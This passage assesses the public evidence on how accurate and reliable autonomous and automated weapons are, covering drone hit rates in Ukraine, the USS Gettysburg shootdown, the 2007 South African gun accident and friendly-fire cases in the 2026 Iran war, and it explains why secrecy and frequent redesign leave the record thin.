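The most specific combat figure is for the HX-2, whose accuracy in Ukraine the German newspaper WELT put at about 35 per cent, according to Militarnyi's *WELT*. Politico reported that Helsing's drones had hit their targets five times out of 14 in the Donbas. That is 36 per cent, so the two outlets are probably describing the same flights, and their figures should count as one measurement. With only 14 attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 13 to 65 per cent.

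Helsing answers that, after recent tests at the front, the unit that had tried the HX-2 asked for more than 1,000 more. This is evidence that soldiers find the drone useful, but the hit rate could still be low, since a drone that destroys a tank one time in three may be very good value. The request also doesn't show what happened to the nine that missed, which matters much more to anyone living nearby than to the unit placing the order.

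The only comparisons of drones with and without guidance are estimates. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS wrote in 2025 that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful attacks from between 10 and 20 per cent to around 70 or 80 per cent. An improvement is plausible, because a guided drone can finish its attack after losing contact with the pilot, but its size is much less certain. Pilots may use the guidance mostly on trucks in the open, where the software can hold its lock, and fly by hand at bunkers under trees. The guided drones would then succeed more often even if the software made no difference. A fair trial would choose at random which drones used the guidance and send both groups against similar targets.

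Armies want this software mainly because of jamming, and the effects of jamming are no better documented. Ukraine's security service stopped using the Altius in 2024 because the drones often lost contact and failed to hit their targets, according to razomua.media. Anduril says that its drones struck a significant number of Russian targets. Both could be true. If Ukraine launched 100 drones and 30 hit something, Anduril could call that a significant number, and the security service could still reasonably give up on a weapon that failed 70 times. Ukrainian soldiers also found that the Ghost struggled when Russia jammed satellite navigation.

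Even less data is available on weapons that choose their own targets. By early December 2026, no army or manufacturer appeared to have published a combat hit rate for a fully autonomous mode, or the rate at which such weapons attack the wrong target. The directive's aim depends on the second rate. A hit rate can hide these mistakes, because a unit that counts explosions on video may well record a success when a drone hits a farmer's lorry.

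### The South African gun

On 12 October 2007, during an exercise at Lohatla in South Africa, an anti-aircraft gun swung off its target and fired into neighbouring gun positions, killing nine soldiers. The gun was an Oerlikon GDF-005, a twin-barrelled 35-millimetre weapon that can aim at aircraft under computer control. Early press reports mentioned a possible software fault, and people still cite the accident as a case of a robot killing its own side.

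The official inquiry blamed a mechanical failure, reportedly a broken pin, rather than the computer or the crew. By most accounts the gun was also firing at targets on the ground, so it was not choosing aircraft to shoot down. The case is therefore poor evidence about autonomy, but it does illustrate the value of containment. A metal stop that limited how far the gun could turn would have protected the soldiers beside it, whether the fault was mechanical or in the software.

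### USS *Gettysburg*

The *Gettysburg* case is the best documented of the recent accidents. Shortly before 2 a.m. local time on 22 December 2024, the cruiser fired two missiles at two American F/A-18s coming in to land on the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman*. Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking the ships with drones and cruise missiles, and the cruiser's crew mistook the jets for more of these weapons. The first missile destroyed one jet after both crew members had ejected. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. Air Force Times reports that the cruiser's crew also targeted a third jet but didn't fire at it.

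The cruiser's equipment for querying aircraft electronically and displaying their replies had been failing for weeks, breaking down 11 times a day on average, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. Link 16, the network on which ships and aircraft share their positions, had failed for about three hours that evening. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead was also having problems.

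The crew also made mistakes. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new watch had just taken over and didn't know about the identification fault, but should still have recognized the jets as friendly from "multiple data points". Sailors on the cruiser believed all the friendly aircraft had already landed. The investigators held the captain responsible and called his decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent".

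Poor procedure lay behind both. The *Gettysburg* was in charge of air defence for the group of ships but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with them, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Nobody had fully approved that day's air-defence briefing or sent it to every unit. Crew members also hadn't properly reported the equipment faults to their superiors.

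The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion, but omits the faulty equipment. Statistics compiled from such summaries would count this accident as human error. Yet a Navy officer told reporters that the identification problem affected other ships too, and the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the combat system these ships use to track and engage targets.

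The captain decided to shoot, so the decision itself involved little autonomy. As with the Tornado in 2003, human approval did not protect against a false picture that the equipment had helped to create.

Human supervisors were also slow to limit the damage. A voice on the radio called "stop shooting at us", but the officer in charge of the watch did not order a ceasefire until almost five minutes after the first report of the attack. The second jet was only about a minute behind the first, so someone would have had to understand the mistake and stop the firing within that minute to keep the second jet from becoming a target.

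### The Iran war of 2026

Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait around 7 a.m. on 2 March 2026, two days after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. All six crew members survived. The first official account, CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses". The phrase suggested a missile battery, and for a day the incident looked like the clearest case of automated air defence going wrong since 2003.

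A piloted jet, rather than an autonomous weapon, probably shot down the three US F-15Es. On 3 March, people familiar with the episode said they suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. The Wall Street Journal's sources described one jet firing three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. Rogoway (2026), in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles*, couldn't confirm this independently but thought it fitted the damage and the survival of the crews. *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026) reports that three Iranian pilots claimed on state television in June that their raid had caused the confusion.

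If the Journal's sources are right, a person chose all three targets and the missiles only homed in on them. A former American fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a pilot should query an unknown aircraft electronically and, if no friendly answer comes, go and look at it. So the most likely cause is human error or a breach of procedure. But it isn't clear whether the F-15Es had their identification equipment switched on, and a fault in that equipment would make the failure partly technical.

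The explosion in Bahrain a week later is more likely to have been a machine fault. Before dawn on 9 March, a blast over the Mahazza neighbourhood injured 32 people and damaged about 60 homes. The US military said that an Iranian drone had hit the area. Landay, Pell and Hartman (2026), in *Patriot missile involved in Bahrain blast likely US-operated, analysis finds*, reported that academic researchers disagreed. Landay, Pell and El Dahan (2026) reported on 21 March that Bahrain had since acknowledged that a Patriot was involved, but said that the missile had intercepted a drone.

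In *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, Lewis, Duitsman and Lair (2026) use videos, satellite images and photographs of the damage. They calculate that a Patriot interceptor was no more than about 240 metres up, and probably above the damaged streets, when a bright flash occurred. The damage spread over several blocks with no crater, which suggests an explosion in the air. Fragments hit a house 120 metres further along the interceptor's path, and nobody has produced wreckage from a drone.

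Lewis and his co-authors consider four explanations. The battery may have fired two interceptors at one target, as Patriot crews often did in this war, and the second may have misfired. The interceptor may have hit a real drone at low altitude. The crew may have fired at a false radar signal. Or the interceptor may have missed a drone that then blew up over the houses by itself. They judge the misfire most plausible, and hold with moderate to high confidence that an American-operated interceptor flew over the neighbourhood.

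The three explanations involve different kinds of failure. A misfire is a mechanical failure, while a shot at a false signal is a detection error that the crew may or may not have had time to catch. A successful interception just above people's roofs might involve no malfunction, only a reckless decision or a bad rule about where to shoot. The published evidence doesn't establish whether the battery was in automatic mode or a soldier approved the launch, so the case can't be used as evidence for or against autonomy.

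The cause of the most recent loss, an American F-16 that went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December, is even less clear. According to The American Conservative's *Iran War Day 281*, the US military is investigating, and Iran claims that another F-16 shot it down. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. F-16 Downed Near Strait Of Hormuz Was Apparently Hit* (2026) relays a trade-press report that also blames another American fighter. Even if that is true, the case would involve a pilot rather than an automated battery.

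The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) comes closest to a total for the war, listing 81 American aircraft lost or damaged by 5 October. It attributes three of them, the F-15Es, to friendly fire. It also lists at least 45 Reaper drones but does not give a cause for each loss, and it warns that secrecy and uncertain attribution could change the numbers. The total could easily include a Reaper that a friendly air-defence crew shot down by mistake.

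### Why the record is so thin

Secrecy is much of the reason that public accounts describe mostly very good or very bad results. The public learned about the worst trials through leaks, and about many of the best results from manufacturers and from generals who were about to buy the weapon. These sources have little reason to report an ordinary day when the drone did fairly well. Even when the Navy released the investigation in the *Gettysburg* case, it blacked out many of the conclusions.

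Some of this secrecy is justified, because an enemy who learned that a drone misses in fog would attack in fog. But a military could publish how many attacks a type of drone made in a year and how many hit the wrong thing, without saying where or in what weather. An independent office with access to secret files could then check whether the conditions were realistic.

Another problem is that sometimes nobody has counted the totals needed to calculate an error rate. The Houthis had tried to attack US Navy forces more than 200 times by the end of 2024, and in the *Gettysburg* case American ships hit one friendly jet and narrowly missed another. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many friendly aircraft flew past those ships while the crews were ready to fire, and on how many of those occasions the identification equipment was working.

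Constant redesign makes good evidence go out of date in both war and testing. If a unit gets new drone software every two weeks and flies 40 missions with each version, even 40 successes can only rule out a failure rate above about 7 per cent before the next update arrives. Slower updates would produce better statistics, but the drone would be worse against an enemy who changes his jamming every month.

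Investigators can't always tell afterwards whether a pilot or the software chose the target, because wreckage rarely reveals this. The flight log would show it, but the log usually burns with the drone or ends up with the enemy. Designers could have the drone transmit a few bytes just before impact to report which mode it was in. But armies use the autonomous mode mostly where jamming is heavy, so the message would often fail to arrive.
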